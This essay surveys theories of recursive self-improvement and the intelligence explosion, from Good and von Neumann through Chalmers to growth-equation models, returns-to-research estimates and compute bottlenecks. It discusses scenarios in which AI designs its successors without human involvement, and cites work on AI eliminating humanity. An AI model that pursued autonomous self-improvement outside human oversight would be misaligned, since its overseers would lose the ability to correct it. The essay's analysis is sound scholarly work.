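# Can an Intelligence Explosion Be Predicted from Theory? Recursive Self-Improvement and the Limits of Extrapolation

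## What do recursive self-improvement and intelligence explosion mean?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines design better machines, which design better ones in turn, until they far surpass human ability. The mathematician I. J. Good named the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would be better at it than people and could design machines better than itself. Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The process that drives such an explosion is now called recursive self-improvement,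 in which AI improves AI and each improvement raises the capacity to make the next.

The idea predates Good's famous paper. The AI-risk researcher Muehlhauser (2012) recounts that Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon surpass people, and that Good himself spoke of an "explosion" in 1959. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, published three years before the famous paper, Good (1962) thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine to match a human baby would cost many times more, but one to match a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. On this view, a machine that reached ordinary human ability would soon reach genius. By "explosive" Good meant far faster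 than any science had ever advanced.

Good wrote that people would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both before they could design an ultraintelligent machine. To that end, most of his paper develops a theory of memory and meaning from the psychologist Donald Hebb's proposal that thoughts correspond to groups of neurons that fire together. Good made no apology for speculating, since the share of speculation has to be highest when a field is young. He also suggested that designers might not have to solve the theory of meaning first, because a large artificial neural network, suitably set up, might learn the meanings of words from reward and punishment, much as a child does.

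Good's dates were wrong. In 1962 he guessed 1978, adding that his expectations might be mistaken. In the 1965 paper he called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but no one did. He did much better on design, expecting a very large neural network, trained partly by reinforcement and highly able with language, though he also imagined tiny radio transmitters linking its artificial neurons. The missed date does not refute his argument, which concerns what would happen once such a machine existed, but it does count against his sense of how near the machine was, which he based on the same speculative understanding of intelligence.

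### Three claims that often travel together

People who say that recursive self-improvement has arrived, or is about to, may have any of these in mind:

- AI helps to improve AI.
- The help makes progress in AI accelerate.
- The acceleration carries AI far beyond people in a short time.

Recursive self-improvement can occur without an intelligence explosion. Suppose a laboratory needs twelve months to double the efficiency of its models, and AI assistants cut that to six. AI is now helping to improve AI, but if each later doubling also takes six months, the pace has increased only once. Steady doubling is already exponential growth, so acceleration here means that each doubling takes less time than the last, such as six months, then five, then four. Even that sequence might last only a few rounds before good ideas became scarce or a physical limit intervened, leaving AI only modestly better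 than when it started.

Nobody seriously disputes that AI helps to improve AI. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Evidence that progress is accelerating is harder to find. The critic Salvaggio reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that the evaluation group METR has estimated that Anthropic's models gained in one year what would earlier have taken two. But a doubled pace is consistent with both the start of a lasting acceleration and a one-time increase.

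*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes the initial speed-up when AI takes over some kind of research from whether progress then keeps accelerating and how far it can go. Continued acceleration depends on how much extra output each extra unit of research effort yields, while the total possible improvement depends on the room left before physical limits. In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, AI software improves very rapidly by a factor of about a thousand and then slows down. The process would then have faded before achieving most of the conceivable improvement.

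Researchers often claim more about self-improving AI than their evidence shows. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviewed 114 studies and recorded what each one claimed and measured. In 26 of them, the researchers claimed to have improved the improvement procedure as well as the final system. This claim can be tested directly by giving an early and a late version of the procedure the same starting system and budget, then comparing the successors they produce. Only four of the 26 studies made that comparison. To show that the gains compound, researchers would have to repeat it and find the advantage growing. Without such a test, a higher final score could come from a procedure that has not improved but has run for longer.

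Fortune reports that the leading AI companies define recursive self-improvement differently. Some count any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, while others require AI to pursue that improvement fully autonomously. Anthropic uses the strict definition, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human involvement, and adds that "we are not there yet" and that the outcome is not inevitable. Recursive self-improvement has therefore been happening for years under the loose definition but has not begun under the strict one. Good's argument depends on whether each gain makes the next one easier to get, which neither definition addresses. That could happen while people are still in charge of the research, and it could fail to happen even with full automation if returns diminished steeply.

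### One program, or a whole laboratory

Salvaggio asks what exactly the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. The phrase suggests a single program that rewrites its own code, and programs that do something like this have existed for a long time. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives the example of an optimising compiler, a program that turns human-written code into a version that runs faster. Applying the compiler to its own code might make it 20% more efficient. A second application might add 3%, and after a few more there is nothing left to gain, because each new compiler uses the same optimisation methods as the last. Yampolskiy reserves the word "recursive" for software that "gets better at getting better", and in 2015 he knew of no working example.

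AI laboratories in 2026 run a different kind of loop. AI agents (models that can use tools and carry out long tasks) write software and run experiments. Human researchers choose most of the problems and judge what the results are worth. The experiments and the training of the next model both run on chips, and that model then powers the next set of agents. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats this sort of arrangement as a possible route for recursive improvement, which need not involve one AI rewriting itself. Improvement is recursive if the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next. Good's original argument fits this reading well enough, since his machine designs other machines.

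A program editing its own text could in principle go round the loop in seconds, while a laboratory has to train a new model, which took about three months when Forethought wrote in 2025. The time each trip around the loop takes, called its generation time, depends on what AI is improving. The quickest loop is Forethought's software feedback loop, in which AI improves the algorithms, data and training methods of later AI while the stock of chips stays fixed. Better chip designs take many months to reach a data centre, and new chip factories take years to build.

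A single slow step can also limit the speed of the whole loop. Agents that write code ten times faster will not speed up research tenfold if the experiments still take a week on the same chips. Anthropic expects that human review could become the bottleneck if people cannot check code as quickly as Claude produces it.

Much of what is called self-improvement is more modest than either picture. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and distinguished improvement against a fixed outside standard, such as a set of test questions, from open-ended improvement, in which the system also changes the standard or the improvement process. Nearly all the papers dealt with the fixed-standard kind, usually with people auditing the results. But the survey could cover only published work, and the most advanced attempts are likely to be inside companies that choose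 what to publish.

### Theory, abstraction and extrapolation

When Good wrote, nobody had observed such a loop. He reasoned from general ideas about intelligence to a case far outside anyone's experience. People often reason this way, and the example of a spring shows why it works and how it fails.

If a spring stretches by one centimetre under a load of 100 grams, it will stretch by two under 200 grams. The rule that stretch is proportional to load, called Hooke's law, is a small piece of theory, meaning a general statement that lets us work out cases we have not tried. It is also an abstraction, because it describes the spring by a single number, its stiffness, and leaves out details such as the metal, the thickness of the wire and the shape of the coil. We don't need those details to predict that a load of 150 grams will stretch the spring by 1.5 centimetres.

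Predicting the stretch at 20 kilograms is extrapolation, which means using a theory or trend to predict cases outside the range in which people have tested it. The law predicts a stretch of two metres, but a real spring of that size would have pulled out into a crooked wire well before then, and it would not spring back. Nobody could tell this from the measurements up to 200 grams alone, because the law leaves out details that make little difference at small loads but determine what happens at large ones. Extrapolation can still be justified, though. Someone who understood the metal could estimate the load at which the law would fail, and could rely on the law below that load even for weights nobody had tested.

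In Good's argument, intelligence plays the role of stiffness. He treated it as something that machines can have in greater or lesser amounts, and that makes them better at designing machines. He knew that an inference could fail when the scale changed. A note to his 1962 essay cites a warning from a colleague, R. A. Fairthorne, that experiments on artificial neural networks with too few components may be very misleading, much as small models can mislead mechanical engineers. In the same essay, Good accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it unlikely.

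The mathematician John von Neumann had already described a runaway process similar to Good's in a lecture of December 1949, published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He observed that a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, which suggests that complexity must fall from maker to product. Yet living things have produced descendants far more complex than themselves. To explain the difference, von Neumann proposed a critical size below which an automaton can build only simpler automata, and above which each can build others that are more complex and more capable, so that the process "can become explosive". He thought that, with a reasonable choice of elementary parts, the threshold would be in the millions of parts.

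He then said that nobody yet knew what "complication" was or how to measure it, and that the claim would stay vague until people had studied some critical examples in detail. Physicists had needed long experience with the simplest mechanical and thermal systems before they could abstract the right concepts of energy and entropy.

When Good wrote in 1965, "intelligence" had no agreed unit, and there was no working example of the process it was meant to explain. The prediction of an intelligence explosion therefore came from theory, decades before there were data to test it. This raises the questions of how far anybody was entitled to trust the prediction then and how far anybody can trust it now, when AI does a measurable share of AI research but all the measurements come from a period in which people still direct the work.

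## Could an AI that understands intelligence use that understanding to improve itself?

Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at designing machines, but that leaves open how it would find the improvements. One answer is that it would know how intelligence works. A plain version of this answer appears in *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* (2010), a long discussion on the internet forum LessWrong. The SIAI was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a charity concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. One commenter, who admitted to not being an AI researcher, thought that nobody could build a general AI (one that can do most kinds of intellectual work) without first understanding intelligence. Such an AI "will know what intelligence is (since we do)" and could therefore modify it. Written out in steps, the argument is:

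1. To build a general AI, people must understand intelligence.
2. The AI can acquire the understanding that its builders had.
3. Anyone who understands a mechanism can improve it.
4. The improved AI understands intelligence better than the old one did, so it can improve the mechanism again.

The machine in this argument was already called a "seed AI". In a 1999 mailing-list message, *Re: seed AI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a research fellow at the institute, claimed to have invented the term. He defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it.

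In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Yudkowsky described intelligence as many specialised parts that depend on each other. He blamed earlier failures in AI on "physics envy", the search for a single simple principle. He thought a successful project would probably start with a primitive but complete set of parts. This first system, a seed AI, could then use whatever intelligence it had to build more. It would have access to its own source code, while people can't easily improve themselves this way because they can't observe the lower levels of their own minds. In Yudkowsky's example, you can remember a birthday party, but you can't remember your hippocampus encoding the memory.

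### Chalmers's version

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument a stricter form that does not require anyone to understand intelligence. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His three premises are that there will be AI, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. Each premise applies only if nothing, such as a war or a ban on research, prevents people or machines from using their abilities.

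The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that can easily be improved to make more intelligent ones. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible, since parents can't improve the process to produce a genius. Simulating a particular brain in detail has the same drawback, because past a certain point a more faithful simulation is no more intelligent. Chalmers thought machine learning probably was extendible. If a learning algorithm produced a human-level system, people could soon improve the algorithm and let the system learn for longer.

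The step from AI+ to AI++ needs a stronger assumption, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. But Chalmers also considered gains that shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, in which case intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point.

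To support the thesis, he compared Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that a fairly small difference in ability was enough to separate someone who designs a computer from someone who designs nothing important. This is weak evidence, because Turing also had years of mathematical training and the work of earlier logicians to build on.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of technology, complained that Chalmers had refused in a talk to define AI, AI+ or AI++ and had given no reasons for his premises. The published article defines the terms and gives reasons for the premises, though it still has no unit for intelligence. For readers who doubt that intelligence is a single quantity, Chalmers offered a version of the argument based on a narrower capacity, such as programming ability. If people can build systems that program better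 than they do, and better programmers can build better programmers in the same proportion, programming ability would explode. Other abilities would follow only if they rose along with it, and Chalmers left open how far they would. This version is easier to test than Good's, since we can measure how well a system programs.

### What a compiler gains by compiling itself

Understanding a mechanism does not guarantee that it can be improved much. Thermodynamics limits an engine working between 800 and 300 kelvin to converting at most 62.5% of its heat into work. If the engine already converts 50%, perfect understanding can increase its output from the same heat by no more than a quarter.

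A closer comparison is Yampolskiy's example of a compiler that optimises its own code and soon stops improving. To see why, suppose that programmers write a compiler with good optimisation methods and compile it with an old compiler that has none. The resulting compiler, A, produces fast programs but is itself slow, because the old compiler did not optimise it.

When compiler A compiles its own source code, the output, B, does exactly what A does, only faster. Running B on the same source code produces another copy of B, because A and B apply the same methods to the same text. A small further gain is possible if the compiler has a setting for how hard it searches for optimisations. A commenter in the 2010 thread pointed out that the time saved in one round can then be used for a harder search in the next, but that this still does not lead to runaway improvement.

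Another commenter replied that compilers have this limit because the program they produce must do the same thing as the program they were given, which restricts how much better it can be. An AI that designs AI can produce a successor that works in a completely different way. The compiler therefore shows that a program can have full access to its own code and great skill at rewriting it, yet gain only once, but it does not show that self-improvement must stop. For the gains to continue, each version must be better at finding improvements as well as faster at applying known ones.

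*Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, a critical essay, gives the example of a Babylonian mathematician uploaded into a supercomputer. Thinking faster would not by itself give him modern science. Even with a detailed explanation of how his mind worked, he would still have to discover how to make a better one.

### How deep learning removed the need to understand

Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything, which was always a counterexample to the claim that people must understand intelligence before they can build it. Chalmers used this fact to argue that people could produce intelligence too. Good had also allowed that a neural network might learn things for which its designers had no theory.

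Deep learning made it practical to build capable AI systems without fully understanding how they work. Programmers write a training procedure, which produces the rules that the finished system follows. The system starts as a network of random numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. The procedure runs the network on an example, measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. After a huge number of these adjustments, the network may be able to write working programs, even though nobody chose the weights or can fully explain what they do. Its makers understand the training procedure far better than the system it produces.

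Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute) explain in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022) why the older view had seemed reasonable. In 2003 no approach to AI worked very well, so researchers might well have to understand intelligence to make progress. Once they understood it, the obvious plan was to build a small, clean AI that could take over the work of improving itself. According to Soares and Bensinger, Yudkowsky was somewhat surprised that people learned so little about intelligence and that fairly brute-force methods produced so much of it anyway.

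Soares and Bensinger argue that the important conclusion still holds: a sufficiently capable AI will quickly improve until it is far beyond people. They say the institute discussed self-improvement mainly to answer those who thought AI could never get far past human ability. A commenter disputes this history, saying that the institute intended to build a seed AI. If so, the institute's plan also relied on understanding intelligence, and deep learning counts against that plan. Soares and Bensinger also cite AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games and far surpassed human players. It shows that a machine can go beyond human knowledge in a narrow field. But people designed AlphaZero's learning method, and the program did not redesign it, so it is not an example of recursive self-improvement.

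Deep learning also undermines the claim that an AI can acquire its builders' understanding of intelligence, because they have very little to pass on. A language model can be trained on everything researchers have written about training and still be no better than they are at explaining how its weights produce its answers. Access to those weights would give it an enormous file of numbers without an explanation of what they do. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Seed AI* concedes that neural networks may have much more difficulty improving themselves than systems designed to do so.

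### Improvement by trial and selection

Improvement can still continue without anyone understanding how the thing being improved works. For thousands of years farmers improved wheat by sowing seed from their best plants, without knowing any genetics. They needed variation, a way to tell which plants were better, and a way to keep the better ones. A commenter in the 2010 thread gave the example of a voice-recognition circuit that came from a genetic algorithm, a program that varies designs and keeps the most successful. Some of the circuit's parts were connected to nothing, yet it failed without them.

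Trial and selection can be slow, though, and the same thread contains a simple model of why. Suppose each new design is a random draw from the same range of possibilities. The chance that the *n*th design is the best so far is 1/*n*, so the expected number of record-breaking designs after *n* attempts is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*. Ten attempts give about three records, a thousand give between seven and eight, and a million give about fourteen. To do better than this, the designer has to propose better candidates as well as more of them. Understanding helps, since a researcher who knows why one change worked can better guess what to try next. A more capable AI also helps if its proposals are better for any reason.

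Computer scientists have tried both routes to self-improvement. The purest form of the understanding route is the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved the change beneficial. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) report in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that practical systems have replaced such proofs with tests. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, a language model rewrites the code that organises its own work, and scores on outside benchmarks determine whether a change counts as progress.

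Much depends on the quality of the test. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which models that reviewed their own answers stopped improving after a few rounds, and others in which models without outside feedback often made their reasoning worse. Even with a good test, selection improves what the test measures, so a system selected for its scores on programming problems may get no better at deciding which experiments are worth running. Chalmers left open this gap between programming ability and other abilities.

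### Does a system need to know itself?

Zhang and colleagues think these systems lack the introspection they need to keep improving themselves without outside help. Introspection here means a system's ability to simulate and evaluate its own operation and work out which changes to make. They hypothesize that language models can sustain self-improvement on their own only above a threshold, much as von Neumann thought that machines could build more complex machines only above a critical size.

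A program can contain a complete description of itself without needing a description of the description, and so on forever. Programmers achieve this by writing the program in two parts, a piece of text and a set of instructions that use the text twice, once as a recipe for rebuilding the instructions and once as data to copy. A program that prints its own source code in this way is called a quine. Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result in the theory of computation, generalises the technique by showing that programs can obtain their own source code and then do any computation with it.

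From this, Zhang and colleagues construct a program that runs a simulation of itself and uses it to guide changes to its own code. They prove that, under their definitions, this program is equivalent to a Gödel machine. They also prove that improvement is undecidable in general, so no procedure can correctly judge every possible change, even when the program has a perfect description of itself. They find that current language models have only "quasi-introspection", such as some ability to monitor their own reasoning, without full access to the mechanism behind it.

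Zhang and colleagues call introspection a "candidate necessary condition" for complete and autonomous self-improvement in their formal setting. The theorem shows that a self-describing program can exist, but the proofs do not establish that gains compound only if a system can introspect. Living things pass on a description of themselves in their DNA, and selection has made some of their descendants far more complex without any organism having to simulate itself. An AI laboratory already has the training code and the weights, so an agent can change the code, train a successor and test it without first predicting the outcome from a model of its own workings.

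The experiments are also inconclusive. Self-improving systems might level off because they can't introspect, because their tests are poor, or because of model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models lose variety and get worse. Zhang and colleagues say that model collapse would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself. Introspection might well make improvement faster or more reliable, but they have not shown that gains can't compound without it.

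### What a system can't get from inside itself

If improvement depends on tests, then it depends on the world where the tests take place. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, turned this into an objection to the intelligence explosion. He looked at prediction, an essential part of intelligence, and modelled the AI as a Bayesian reasoner, which gives each hypothesis a starting probability (its prior) and revises it in the light of data. For a hypothesis H and data D, the rule is:

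P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

Here P(H | D) is the probability of the hypothesis after seeing the data, P(H) is the prior, P(D | H) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and P(D) is the overall probability of the data. The reasoner can improve its predictions by calculating more accurately or faster, starting from a better prior, or getting better data. A perfect calculation can't be made more accurate, and the hardware limits how fast it can run. The reasoner has no basis for choosing a better prior, because the prior is what it believes before it has learned anything, and it has to get data from outside itself.

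Suppose a coin is either fair or weighted to land heads 60% of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. After six heads in ten tosses, the probability that it is weighted is 55%. A reasoner that makes itself a million times faster gets the same 55% sooner, but it needs more tosses to become more certain.

Benthall says the argument is not decisive, and it has gaps. A limit at perfection matters little if real systems are far from it, and exact Bayesian calculation is infeasible for most realistic problems. Better algorithms can therefore help a great deal without any new data. In chess, the rules already determine which moves are best, and by 2010 the program Rybka had a rating of 3265, compared with 2851 for Garry Kasparov at his peak. An AI laboratory can also buy chips and run experiments, so it doesn't have to rely on self-modification alone. Benthall's argument is strongest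 against an isolated program that can only modify its own source code, though it also identifies what could slow self-improvement in a laboratory.

The AI researcher François Chollet has objected that intelligence depends on its surroundings. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017) discusses Chollet's essay in a post on the blog *Windows on Theory* and agrees that people who changed history usually had more than intelligence to help them. He mentions William James Sidis, a famous child prodigy who did not live up to his early promise. If intelligence achieves little without the right tools, colleagues and opportunities, a machine that raised its intelligence and changed nothing else might not achieve much.

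But Barak draws a different conclusion from Chollet, because the surroundings improve too. Science has accelerated because scientists use its results to get more results. Quantum physics helped engineers build better computers, and computer simulations now help physicists. Barak adds that even a simulated population of average people would speed up discovery if it were large and fast enough. The uploaded Babylonian would also have better prospects if he had colleagues and a laboratory. Chollet's objection is therefore a serious problem for a lone program that rewrites itself, but a much smaller one for a process that also improves the tools and experiments.

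### The version that survives

The argument from understanding, as the commenter stated it, fails because people have built capable AI without understanding intelligence very well, so they had little understanding to pass on to it. A version closer to Chalmers's extendible method avoids this problem. People have a method for making capable AI, and they can improve it by experiment. AI already does part of that work, including writing most of the code at Anthropic. If better AI does the work better, each improvement can help produce the next, even if no one ever explains what intelligence is.

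We should expect less from this version than from seed AI, because a laboratory completes each cycle of improvement much more slowly than a program that edits itself. An AI that understood intelligence might also have been able to calculate how much better its successor would be, whereas researchers using trial and selection have to build the successor and measure it. They would therefore have to test Chalmers's proportionality thesis by experiment, checking whether a system that is 10% better at AI research produces a successor that is at least 10% better again, even after researchers have used up the easiest improvements.

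## Under what conditions would self-improvement speed up rather than fade?

When a laboratory's AI improves its own software, the same chips can do more research, which speeds up the next improvement. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so the next one also takes more work. Progress speeds up if the first effect is stronger and fades if the second is.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary laboratory where AI systems running on a fixed stock of chips do all the research. Each AI researcher writes one paper a month. After enough papers, the software becomes twice as efficient, and the same chips can run twice as many researchers. The laboratory starts with one researcher and needs two papers for the first doubling, which therefore takes two months.

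Suppose the first doubling of the workforce needs two papers, which one researcher writes in two months, and each later doubling needs three times as many papers as the last. The second doubling needs six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The third needs 18, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If each doubling instead needs only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second needs three papers and takes a month and a half, and the third takes just over a month. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so any number of doublings would take less than eight months in total.

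Ideas get harder to find in both cases. The workforce doubles each time, so progress accelerates if the number of papers needed for the next doubling grows by less than a factor of two, and fades if it grows by more.

### The growth equation

Most recent models of an intelligence explosion adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of technology. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much research work it can do on a given stock of chips. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the equation as:

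dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, R is the amount of research effort, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, the gain is smaller because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves A by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of A.

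When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, R is proportional to A. We can put A in place of R and choose units that make the constants equal to 1:

dA/dt = A^λ × A^(1−β) = A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates. If they are equal, the growth rate stays constant and A grows exponentially. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls.

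The ratio r = λ/β therefore determines the outcome, with a dividing line at r = 1, much as a nuclear chain reaction grows only if each fission causes more than one other on average. Economists call r the returns to research. It is the number of times that software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. To see why, take λ = 1. The equation then makes A^β roughly proportional to the total research done, so doubling that total multiplies A by 2^(1/β), which is r doublings. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, which is above 1 in exactly the same cases.)

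If β is 1, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The table shows how much r affects the time needed for ten doublings, which multiply A by 1,024.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Ten doublings, as a multiple of the first doubling time | Ten doublings, if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 20 | 10 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 | 5 years |
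| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 | 2.9 years |

If r is 1.2, the infinitely many later doublings would together take less than another year, while if r is 0.8, the eleventh doubling alone takes two years. An estimate of 1.0 that could be off by 0.2 in either direction is therefore too imprecise to predict whether progress will accelerate or fade.

With β at 1, the example needs a λ of 1.2 to get an r of 1.2, but Jones's λ is never above 1, because adding researchers does not usually make each of them more productive. We can instead hold λ at 1 and vary β, as Forethought does in its own figures. Ten doublings then take 6.3 times the first doubling time if r is 1.2, and 25 times if r is 0.8, so the conclusion is the same.

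Progress can also be very fast while it is slowing. In one Forethought example, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after AI takes over all the research takes one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about thirtyfold in just under a year. Forethought very roughly compares this to the yearly gain of leading AI systems in 2025 from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. If r were 3, each doubling would be shorter than the last, with the next three taking 19, 12 and 7.6 days.

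### How researchers have estimated r

No laboratory yet runs entirely on AI researchers, so estimates of r come from past human research. If software and research effort have both grown at steady rates, the equation implies that r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if software doubles every year while effort doubles every two years, r is 2.

The research group Epoch AI did this for computer vision. It measured software progress by the fall in the computing power needed to train a system to a given accuracy, and effort by the number of researchers in the field. Its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought reports Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under constraints), 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing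 systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, extended the work to language models, using the number of published papers as the measure of research effort. Their central estimate of r was 1.89, with a range from 1.07 to 3.21. They also measured effort by staff and computing power at OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. They estimated that software efficiency grew at a continuously compounded rate of 1.1 a year, computing power at 1.3 and staff at 0.85. If computing power counts for two-thirds of research effort and staff for one-third, effort grew at about 1.15 a year, which makes r slightly less than 1. Whether r is above or below the threshold of 1 for language models therefore depends on how we measure research effort.

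Both measures have faults. A count of papers about language misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which language models largely owe to computer vision. Figures from a single company leave out the academic research it draws on. Ho and Whitfill think including it might raise the estimate, because academic effort has probably grown more slowly. Their figure for software progress is also a single average rate, so it can't show whether r has been rising or falling.

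Most of these estimates also concern the cost of training a system, whereas the number of AI researchers a laboratory can employ depends on the cost of running one. All of them come from periods when the research workforce grew much more slowly than it would in an explosion. Jones wrote his equation for whole economies, whose research effort grows by a few per cent a year. Applying it to a workforce that grows a thousandfold within a few years is a large extrapolation, and Ho and Whitfill warn that the equation may be wrong in that case.

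For example, they note that the equation doesn't limit how much research can happen at once, so it implies that a large enough workforce would make almost unlimited progress in five minutes. In practice, some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and researchers have to wait for experiments to finish.

### When experiments run short of chips

Improving AI software requires chips for experiments, and in the software feedback loop a rapidly growing AI workforce has to share a fixed number of chips.

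How much this matters depends on how far extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. Ho and Whitfill first consider a moderate case, called a Cobb-Douglas function. They guess that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on computing power. In a competitive market, this would mean that a 1% increase in researchers, with no extra chips, raises research effort by only a third of 1%. The r that matters for an explosion is then a third of the original estimate, so their figure for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and all their other estimates also end up below 1. If experiments are so essential that research effort eventually grows only as fast as the supply of chips, a software explosion is impossible whatever r is.

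*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* sets out a formula of this stricter kind. Let L be the amount of thinking and K the computing power for experiments, with both equal to 1 today. If they have equal weights, research effort is:

(½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

A negative ρ (rho) means that neither input can fully replace the other. If ρ is −0.2 and L grows without limit, L^ρ approaches zero and research effort approaches (½)^(−5), which is 32. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* states that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress only about 30 times faster. After this large, one-time increase, additional researchers would contribute almost nothing, and progress would slow as ideas got harder to find.

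The bottleneck may be less severe, for three reasons. Forethought points out that better algorithms have also reduced the computing power that experiments need, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them every year. Able researchers might also learn more from each experiment by designing it carefully. And the ratio of computing power to researchers has changed enormously as the field has grown, yet neither has become a hard limit. But this record is weaker evidence if some discoveries can be tested only on models close to the largest size, because a company can run very few experiments of that kind, however little computing power the small ones need.

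Nobody has good measurements of how far thinking can replace experiments in AI research. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen budgets of computing power and comparing the improvements they find. They also suggest testing how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, a shortage of chips would slow research much less.

### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

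In the growth equation, doubling A means the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability. Ord points out that this describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence. The difference matters because some work is beyond a researcher of limited ability, no matter how many copies there are.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds it implausible that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The usual equation implies that they would. Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work each chip does on the tasks AI can do. In this model, an explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

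Efficiency alone is not enough. Suppose that AI does 90% of research tasks at no cost, people must do the other 10%, and research needs every task in fixed proportions. People can then spend all their time on the remaining tenth, so research goes ten times faster, but making AI more efficient can't speed it up any further. Capability alone is not enough either. If AI learns to do more tasks but gets no cheaper to run, the same amount of AI work is spread over more tasks. The workforce then stops growing while ideas keep getting harder to find.

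Tadepalli estimates a separate value of r for each. For efficiency, the main evidence is the fall in the computing power needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. Combined with three other estimates, this gives an efficiency growth rate of 0.92 a year. Research staff grew at 0.86 a year, so r is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of the tasks in AI research. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task up to some length and none beyond it, so a longer horizon means AI can do a larger share of the work. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This gives capability returns of 3.45.

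Both figures are very uncertain, with 95% ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs, and both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49% probability of an explosion, because the result depends on which inputs we count as plausible and on the model being right. A more robust result is that efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the combinations, which makes it the more likely obstacle.

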